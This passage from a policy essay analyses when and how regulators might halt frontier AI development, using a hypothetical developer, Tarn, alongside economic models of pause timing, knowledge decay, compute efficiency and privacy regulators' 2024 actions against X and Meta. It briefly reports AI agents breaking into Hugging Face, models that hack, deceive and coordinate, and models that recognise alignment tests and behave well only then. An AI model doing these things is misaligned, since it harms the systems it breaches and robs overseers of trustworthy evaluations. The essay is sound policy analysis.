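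It is a weaker reason to keep training Larch 2. Tarn's customers keep using Larch 1 during a development halt, so the regulator keeps learning from them. The halt does postpone whatever people would learn from Larch 2. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) extends Gans's argument to development and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. That is good advice for faults that appear on a small scale and stay there, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an experiment that did not stay contained.

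*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and covers development as well as deployment. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Its interests differ from society's, and it may know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case result. This is a hard cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. The company may go more slowly without penalty. When there are finitely many possible levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with that worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

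A development halt is a speed limit of zero, and on this reasoning it should last only as long as the evidence supports it. A fixed three-month order would be too rigid if Tarn found and fixed the fault in the second week. The proof also assumes that a regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced. Nobody can measure this reliably for Larch 2 until Tarn has trained it.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

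The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would increase people's expected years of life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

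Waiting is also possible, and it has a cost and a benefit. People continue to die of ordinary causes, while safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Waiting is worthwhile only if

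*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) > *m*₀ − *m*₁

and the best length of time to wait is then (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]. The formula gives these waits:

| Probability of catastrophe today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

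If research hardly reduces the danger, waiting mostly means more deaths from ordinary causes. If research reduces it very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest just after a system becomes available, because researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. This "safety windfall" might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown. He advises developing the system quickly and pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would speed up development.

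For Tarn, this means finishing Larch 2 and then holding it back for testing, which is a deployment halt. The conclusion assumes that all the danger from AI misalignment arrives at launch. Bostrom considers that nearly finished systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, but he treats this as a reason to shorten the pause. If Larch 2 can break out of a test or help build a more dangerous successor inside Tarn, part of the danger comes before he would pause.

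His results also depend on whose interests count, since he deliberately considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which takes the point of view of humanity as a whole, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, which is far below 97%. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A government that cares about people not yet born should accept longer waits than those in the table, if waiting reduces the risk of extinction.

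### How much safety a month buys

How long to wait depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan makes this unknown rate central to his model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He separates the danger of running existing AI, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger AI, which depends on how much stronger it is. A pause removes only the second danger, so stopping Larch 2 leaves Larch 1 as dangerous as it was until research makes it safer.

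Gan's main example starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. He took these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they describe a scenario rather than estimate it from data.

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month and, for fear of a foreign rival, allows no more than 12 months of delay. By the end, safety research has to make the strongest model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without protection, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The limit on delay leaves 30 months for all the work. If safety research is less than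 57% as productive as the example assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

One policy that can meet them is for the developer to halt development, put all its computing power into safety research, and then develop new models at the original pace. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

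The cheapest halt for Tarn would be a different one, in which it moved its chips and staff to serving customers. But in Gan's model, a pause adds no safety knowledge if every chip serves customers. Tarn's regulator may therefore have to choose between a halt that costs Tarn little and one that adds to safety knowledge.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, raises the possibility that safety research may get the computing power it needs without a halt. In the paper, a developer takes that computing power from its customers and keeps building new models at full speed. When customers give up 11.5% of their services during the dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The best policy tested that also slowed work on new models lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

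That result counts against a development halt if the regulator is willing to take only a little from customers. But 51% would be an appalling risk to accept, and as customers give up more, slowing research becomes the way to gain safety with less sacrifice. The same is true when a developer already uses most of its computing power for research. Gan puts the turning point at a research share of 64%, and reports that one leading developer, according to its 2026 accounts, spent at least 73% of its computing budget on something other than serving paying customers.

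### Whether safety researchers need newer models

A common objection to a development halt is that it deprives safety researchers of the systems they need to study. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", and that if the company fell too far behind, it would lose most of its chance to contribute. Bostrom's safety windfall depends on a similar idea, that researchers can probe a system only once it exists.

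The objection was strong in March 2023, when an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute called on all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. In a passage Gans quotes, the signatories said that AI companies and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories said they did not seek "a pause on AI development in general".

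Amodei thinks the pause "made little sense" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His point about experiments is good, but it doesn't fully answer the letter. Auditors and regulators could have used the six months to agree on tests and on what should happen when a model failed them. They didn't need a stronger model to do this, though they might not have done it even with the extra time.

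The objection is much weaker now because existing models hack, deceive and work in groups, so researchers have plenty of bad behaviour to explain. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

During a halt, researchers might still miss faults that appear only in more capable models. They also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so a halt stays useful for only a limited time. A regulator could ask Tarn every few months what its researchers had learned, and let work resume when the findings no longer justified the wait.

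### Work that moves elsewhere

Another objection is that a halt moves dangerous work instead of preventing it. The work could go to a competitor, a foreign laboratory or a smaller model that the order does not cover. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push it into the military, where the public would see less of it.

This is a prisoner's dilemma among companies, a term used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tarn and Fell might both prefer that both slow down, but each gains by continuing if the other stops and loses by stopping if the other continues, so neither stops.

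Displacement can reduce a halt's benefit so much that the halt is no longer worth ordering. In the earlier example, a three-month halt cost $0.9 billion, so it was worthwhile only if it cut the probability of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.9 percentage points. Suppose the halt reduces the risk from Tarn by one point, but Fell hires Tarn's engineers, rushes its own model and adds 0.4 points of risk. The net reduction is 0.6 points, which is less than the 0.9 required. Halting both companies would avoid that particular loss.

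Regulators have some ways to enforce a common limit, because large AI projects need many specialised chips. Gan draws on research showing that computing power is easy to detect and measure, that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some projects do both.

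Some halts are much easier to enforce than others, depending on what Tarn may still do with its chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets out what an inspector would have to check. If Tarn may use its chips only to serve customers, the inspector has to check that none of them is used to train or improve a model. If Tarn may also do safety research, the inspector has to check that the research really is about safety. The easiest halt to enforce is therefore the one that adds least to safety knowledge. As a compromise, Tarn could do safety research on a fixed set of machines, with outside evaluators in the room. An inspector could then confirm that the other machines did no training, though the evaluators would still have to judge whether the research was about safety.

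Developers could also shift their work to smaller models. A rule that covers only training runs above a certain size encourages them to stay just below it. A cap on all the computing power a company uses for research would limit this shift, although better methods would still let Tarn do more with the same chips.

Work that moves abroad is harder to prevent. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the United States could stop its developers for three months and keep most of its lead. The rival would catch up during a three-year halt, so a halt that long would need an international agreement.

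Bostrom sees different dangers in an agreement. If enforcement were weak, work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries, while strict worldwide enforcement could make a temporary ban permanent or give somebody oppressive powers. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use some of its lead to take precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is only a few months, so the pause would be short.

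### Progress that builds up during a halt

During a halt on training, chipmakers can still build better chips, and researchers elsewhere can still find better methods. The unused potential that builds up is called an overhang. When the halt ends, developers could use it all at once, and Bostrom warns that the sudden jump might be riskier than steady progress. People would also have had less experience with the intermediate models.

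The longer the halt, the larger the overhang. If Tarn's computing power doubles every year, it has about 19% more after three months and four times as much after two years. The first increase is modest, but the second could let Tarn skip a generation of models. This growth also lets Tarn catch up after a halt, and the faster it catches up, the less lasting delay the regulator gains.

But Tarn does not have to use the extra chips for a jump. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power quadruples in a year. A developer that used half its computing power for research on stronger models before a one-year pause would need only an eighth of its new total afterwards to follow its old schedule. It could use the rest for safety research. An overhang can therefore make the period after a halt safer, if a rule controls how developers use the extra computing power.

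If an order against every developer lapsed, Tarn and Fell would each have larger data centres and a strong reason to use them before the other did. A limit on research computing or a waiting period for new models could prevent this race, but the rule has to be ready before the halt ends. Without such a rule, the overhang of unused computing power is a good argument against a long halt, though it hardly matters for a short one.

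### Slowing down or stopping

Several people who build frontier models now want a way to slow down, but few want to stop. Axios reports that on June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

The employees' statement of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, came a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. By August 2, the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US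 government to support an international effort to develop them.

They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried about AI that designs its own successors, but weak evidence that they would support an order to stop Larch 2 today.

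By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

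In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training" as well as releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable and officials follow a well-defined process. Amodei opposes a general halt, but his proposal would let a government stop Tarn from training Larch 2 under those conditions.

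Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland argues that the United States should begin a general pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

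Much of the disagreement is about the unmeasured number in Gan's model. If a year or two of research can make advanced AI safe, as Amodei hopes, a modest slowdown among American companies might be enough. If it takes many years, those companies cannot slow down long enough by themselves, and an international agreement becomes necessary. Neither side has strong evidence for its figure. Amodei can point to how much researchers can learn from current models, and Lifland can reply that they could learn a lot without solving the problem.

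Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the waiting period he suggests would probably not provide it. Under his proposal, a new model would wait 60 to 90 days before a developer may use it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it applied throughout. These forecasts are very uncertain, and Amodei has other proposals too.

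Lifland's plan leaves open whether a pause would persuade China to negotiate or give Chinese developers time to catch up, and his forecasts of delay can't show which would happen. The risk that they catch up is smaller if the pause is short and the government decides in advance when work will resume. But a short pause puts less pressure on China to reach a deal before it ends.

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, objects to companies setting the pace at all. His objection has merit even if Amodei is sincere. Evaluators inside Anthropic can check whether it keeps its promises, but Anthropic still decides what to promise, and its rivals may promise less. Amodei partly accepts this point by calling for legislation. A government that took over the decision would still need to know what Tarn's models can do, and for now most of that knowledge is inside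 Tarn.

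## What survives a stoppage and what decays

In the earlier example, a three-month halt cost Tarn $0.9 billion, including $0.2 billion for decay. The decay figure was invented, but researchers have measured several of the losses that a real estimate would include. Some of Tarn's assets would survive a halt unchanged, while others would lose value at very different rates.

| Asset | State after a three-month halt | What reduces its value |
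|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Unchanged | Cheaper ways to train an equally good model |
| Code, data and records | Unchanged | Departure of the people who understand them |
| Test suites and past results | Unchanged | Stronger models, leaked questions, new attacks |
| The team's know-how | Probably a little worse | Departures and lack of practice |
| Chips | Three months older | Newer chips |
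| Lead over rivals | Up to three months shorter | Rivals' progress |

Weights, code and test suites are files, so Tarn can copy them and reopen them later. They may be worth less by then, because their value depends on what others have built in the meantime. Know-how can disappear even if nothing changes outside the company.

### How quickly a workforce forgets

Economists call this loss of know-how organisational forgetting. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found it in American shipyards during the Second World War. Yards needed less labour per ship as they gained experience, which researchers usually measured by the total number of ships a yard had built. The paper found that this measure greatly overstated how long the learning lasted. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes the scholar César Hidalgo,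 gives the paper's estimate as a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep 3% to 14% of its know-how.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on the wartime yards from the National Archives. The data let him account for changes in what each yard was building, since a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship can look as if it has lost knowledge. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

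The most detailed evidence comes from an airliner. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011s it built between 1970 and 1984. Demand was erratic, and yearly output varied from 4 aircraft to 42. The 112th aircraft took about a sixth as much labour as the first, but later ones took more again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. In simplified form, Benkard's model is

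experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + aircraft completed

labour per aircraft ∝ experience^(−0.63)

Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month. If it had stopped completely for three months, it would have kept 88%, and the next aircraft would have taken about 8% more labour. After a year, those figures would have been 61% and about 36%. These are extrapolations, since most of the data behind the formula come from slowdowns rather than complete stops.

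Benkard attributes much of the loss to people changing jobs. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers displace junior ones during layoffs and move up when better jobs opened, so a single opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs.

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski thought Benkard had overstated the forgetting, according to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011). They compared costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and its rival McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had once worked as economists. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. When they also allowed for shortages of parts and other disruptions, forgetting explained much less of the rise in Lockheed's costs.

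A short development halt is more like a strike than a recession, because the same people come back to the same jobs. Supervisors also kept working on the production line during the strikes, as some of Tarn's staff would during a halt that allowed safety research. The strikes are probably the best guide to a three-month order without layoffs, and they suggest the loss would be small.

### From aircraft to AI research

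Forgetting also varies widely outside factories. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, found that know-how faded rapidly at 36 Pennsylvania pizza stores. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, which used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm, found almost no loss.

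| Setting | Know-how kept after three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime shipyards, early estimate | 42–61% | 3–14% |
| Wartime shipyards, later estimate | 83–100% | 48–100% |
| Lockheed L-1011 | 88% | 61% |
| Architectural engineering firm | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Tarn's work is more like the engineering firm's than a shipyard's. Its staff solve new problems and leave behind documents, code and records of experiments that colleagues can consult. But the engineering firm is only one example, and it kept working throughout the seven years.

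What happens to the staff may matter more than the type of work. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) followed individual paramedics at ambulance companies in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them separate the loss of skilled people from the decline in skills among those who stayed. Departures had twice the effect of that decline. They add that poor records can make both losses worse, because newcomers have little to learn from and experienced staff have little to refresh their memories.

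If Tarn keeps its engineers on the payroll, it may avoid most of the damage. But it cannot keep people who would rather build the next model at Fell, and a halt without an end date gives them a reason to leave. A regulator can help by setting a review date when it orders the halt.

Some difficulties after a restart would not be the regulator's fault. When Lockheed introduced a shorter L-1011, only about 70% of its experience carried over, and the first of the new aircraft took about 25% more labour than the older model would have. Tarn might have similar trouble moving from Larch 1 to Larch 2 even without a stoppage.

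AI agents further weaken the comparison with aircraft. An agent's skill is in its weights, so after three months thousands of copies of Larch 1.5 could return to work as able as before. They would need notes on what they had been doing, but Tarn can save those too. On this view, a company that automates its research loses less knowledge during a stoppage.

Relying on agents could also make a company's knowledge more fragile. If Tarn's agents write most of its code, as Claude does at Anthropic, only a few engineers may understand a given part of the training system, and losing one of them would do more harm. An order that also stopped internal use would take away the agents that wrote the code while the remaining staff had to maintain it. Nobody has measured how much knowledge an AI company loses during a stoppage, whether people or agents do the work.

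### Cheaper ways to train the same model

Tarn's checkpoint of Larch 2 doesn't change during a halt, but it becomes cheaper to replace as researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the required computing falls. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), into a single scale of capability. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability extra computing adds when the training method stays the same, and attributes the remaining progress to better methods.

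Their central estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If research elsewhere continued at that pace during a three-month halt, the fraction of the original computing that Tarn would need afterwards is

6^(−3/12) ≈ 0.64

A run that Tarn started after the halt could therefore reach the same result with about 36% less computing. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging across the three Llama families from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year.

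The second column of the table shows the saving after three months. The last column applies to the order that stopped Larch 2 on day 60 of a 90-day run. It shows how long the halt would have to last before starting over with new methods would be cheaper than finishing the last 30 days.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Saving after three months | Restarting becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|
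| None | 0% | Never |
| 4-fold | 29% | 9.5 months |
| 6-fold | 36% | 7.4 months |
| 20-fold | 53% | 4.4 months |
| 50-fold | 62% | 3.4 months |

At the central estimate, Tarn should resume work from its checkpoint after a three-month halt and probably abandon it after a year-long one. The abandoned checkpoint would still be useful for research. The money spent on it is a sunk cost in either case, but the year-long halt would have prevented Tarn from turning it into a product while it was still worth finishing.

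The saving is a benefit of waiting, but Tarn is unlikely to get all of it. Some improvements change a model's basic design, so Tarn cannot add them to a run that is two-thirds finished. Others are rivals' secrets. Even if the remaining $1 billion of work on Larch 2 were all computing, and Tarn could apply every improvement to it, a three-month wait would save $0.36 billion, well below the $0.9 billion cost of the halt. Fell could also use the same improvements to build something better than Larch 2.

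### How much ground a developer loses

Recent progress may have been much faster than the sixfold estimate suggests. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses the figures. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

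At the new pace, a developer that halted for three months would forgo a reduction in loss of about 0.039, which took 21 months to achieve at the old pace. A regulator who relied on the pace of progress before 2026 would have badly underestimated how far a halt could set a developer back.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on the new pace. The record covers only 13 models, so each trend rests on few points. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commentator on the LessWrong forum, suggests as a hypothesis to beat that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years while its research continued and its computing power grew. If gw is right, the new pace probably won't last. OpenAI would also be an example of a developer that fell behind in one kind of training and recovered within months, which should reassure Tarn.

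Pretraining loss also does not capture a large part of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so a halt on pretraining alone would have left that gain available.

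Chips lose value more slowly than methods improve. Early in 2025 Amazon told investors that it would write off some of its servers over five years instead of six because AI technology was changing quickly. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. If the value falls evenly over five years, chips lose 5% of their purchase price in three months, or $150 million on $3 billion of hardware. If it falls over three years, which some sceptics think is more realistic, they lose about 8% in the same three months. These figures rest on accounting assumptions rather than market prices, and the idle cost in the earlier example already includes this loss.

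### When every developer stops

The 36% saving and the lost lead both depend on other people continuing their research. If an order stopped all AI research everywhere, nobody would develop better methods, so Tarn's checkpoint would cost as much to replace as before, and Fell would not gain on Tarn. Tarn would still have idle chips and might still lose staff, but not to rivals doing the work it had to stop.

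No realistic order would stop all research. An order that stopped only large training runs would let Tarn and Fell keep testing ideas in small ones. Each could then finish its next model more cheaply after the halt, and whichever had the better researchers might gain ground. The overhang would be larger than if only computing power had grown.

The chief scientists' proposals raise the same difficulty. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic's concerns include that developers held at a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning,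 which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the time finding better ways to train.

Nobody knows how much a halt on large runs would slow the search for better methods. Progress would slow considerably if the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale, but hardly at all if small experiments are enough. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this.

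An industry-wide halt therefore reduces the decay only as far as it also reduces research, including research that might make models safer.

### When a new version needs new tests

Existing test results still describe a saved checkpoint after a halt. The finished Larch 2 would need new tests even if its training had never been interrupted, so a halt does not waste a final evaluation, because none has taken place yet.

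Safety policies have set rough limits on how far a developer may rely on old results. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, required a full new assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with the efficiency of the training methods) or six months' worth of further fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, that alone would produce a fourfold increase in about nine months, so the six-month condition would usually apply first.

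Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, Opus 4.1 met neither condition when compared with Opus 4, so the policy did not require a full assessment. Anthropic ran some tests anyway. Larch 1.5 might not need a full assessment either if it were a modest upgrade, but Larch 2 almost certainly would.

Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no better way to measure how much the new techniques added. This rule is crude for a halted model. During a three-month stop, half the period would pass even though nobody at Tarn was fine-tuning Larch 1.5. The rule still makes some sense, since outsiders may find new ways to draw dangerous abilities out of an unchanged model.

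OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases coverage on what has changed, not on a set period. It covers an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and an existing model if a significant change in how OpenAI offers it, such as releasing the weights, makes the old report inapplicable.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about what counts as a small change. A developer need not bring in outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the full process. The new model must not score higher on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not know of any change that would raise the risk. A patch that only made Larch 1 refuse dangerous requests more often could qualify. Larch 1.5 probably could not if it were better at hacking, even if it also refused more reliably.

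These rules suggest a way to limit wasted evaluation work in a halt. When Tarn resumes, it could rerun a small set of automated tests on the saved checkpoint, add any new attacks, and keep the rest of its results if nothing important has changed. Experts' attempts to break the safeguards take longer to repeat than these tests, so Tarn should keep full records of them. No developer seems to have published how much of one version's testing it could reuse for the next, though that figure would show how much evaluation work a halt puts at risk.

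### Tests that age without a halt

Even a well-preserved test suite eventually stops being useful. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which an AI model has to write code that passes the project's tests. It became one of the main measures of AI programming skill. By February 2026 OpenAI had concluded that it was no longer useful, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

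SWE-bench stayed useful for about eighteen months, and it lost its value without any regulator ordering a stoppage. A high score had also never shown quite what many readers thought it did. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the benchmark's tests.

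Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, according to Ho and colleagues. METR's evaluators have had the same problem measuring how well models do AI research, the ability that matters most for rules on models that build their successors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

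Safety tests can also fail because newer models recognise them. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. If Larch 1 could not recognise an alignment test and Larch 2 can, Larch 1's good behaviour is poor evidence about Larch 2, and Larch 2's own result may mean little. Tarn would then have to build new tests for Larch 2, however short the stoppage was.

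A halt on Tarn alone would do little to slow this ageing, because rivals would keep releasing models too capable for the old tests. If every developer stopped, the tests would age more slowly, although questions could still leak onto the internet and into later training data. Evaluators could also use the time to write better tests, which might leave Tarn with a more useful test suite than it had before the halt.

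A company that has to stop work could cheaply measure how much it loses. Tarn could record how long its engineers take to do a few standard jobs, such as restarting a failed run, and time the same jobs after the halt. It could also count the people who left, rerun its old tests on the same checkpoint, and note which results it no longer trusted. A regulator could require these records before letting work resume, and would then have a measurement of decay to use when considering the next order.

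## Privacy regulators' orders to stop training

Data-protection authorities have come closer than other regulators to ordering a development halt, because they have intervened in training itself. They did so under privacy laws, which Perez's survey of AI-specific instruments leaves out. The main one in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a legal basis, such as people's consent or its own "legitimate interests", for whatever it does with personal data. That includes training a model on people's posts, so a company can break the law during training even if it never releases the model, and a privacy regulator doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

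Regulators interrupted training on personal data in three prominent cases in 2024.

| Case | Legal power | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Ireland | Urgent application to the High Court | Use of European users' posts from May 7 to August 1, 2024 | For good, as to those posts | X deleted the data; the court made no ruling |
| Meta, European Union | A request, with powers to suspend or ban in reserve | Use of adults' public posts | About eleven months | Meta resumed with more safeguards |
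| Meta, Brazil | A preventive order with a daily fine | Use of personal data under a new privacy policy | 59 days | The regulator approved a compliance plan |

Only the Brazilian regulator issued an order. X stopped because of a promise to a court, and Meta paused in Europe when it agreed to a request.

### X and the next version of Grok

In May 2024 X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's AI model, Grok. X added a dedicated opt-out only in mid-July, and a technical mistake kept some users from getting it immediately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU because X's European company is in Dublin. The regulator asked X to stop using the posts and to defer the next version of Grok, and X refused both requests.

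The Irish regulator then went to court, using section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time. The section lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) explains. According to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024), the regulator argued that X was about to launch a version of Grok trained on the disputed posts, which would compound the problem. But the order it sought concerned the use of personal data to develop, train or refine AI systems, so it might not have applied to a version that had already finished training.

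X's lawyers called the proposed orders "draconian" and warned that X might be unable to run its platform in Europe. They also told the judge that X had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*. If so, Grok surely didn't need those posts. The warning about the platform makes more sense as a complaint about the order's wording, because the regulator wanted it to cover "any machine learning" system that X used. Social media platforms use machine learning to rank posts and catch spam, so an order meant for one chatbot might have affected much of the business.

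On August 8, X promised the court that it would stop using the posts the next morning. On September 4, it made the promise permanent, and its counsel said X had already deleted the data, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). The judge struck out the case without deciding whether X had broken the law.

xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) is dated August 13, five days after the first promise. Grok-2 was probably the version that the regulator had wanted X to defer. X had promised to delete posts, not a model that had learned from them, so the case removed a set of training data and left the next version alone. It wasn't even clear in court which version had used the posts. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, said they were being used to train "the Grok 1 I think it is".

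### Meta's eleven months

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish regulator that it planned to train its Llama models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. From May 22, it sent Europeans more than two billion notices about this. Its new privacy policy was due to take effect on June 26, and ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* took this as a sign that training of the next model would begin soon afterwards. A complaint asked regulators to stop Meta before training began, partly because training would be irreversible, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe*.

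On June 14 Meta agreed to wait. Writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) called the regulator's request "a step backwards for European innovation" and said Meta could not launch its assistant in Europe for now.

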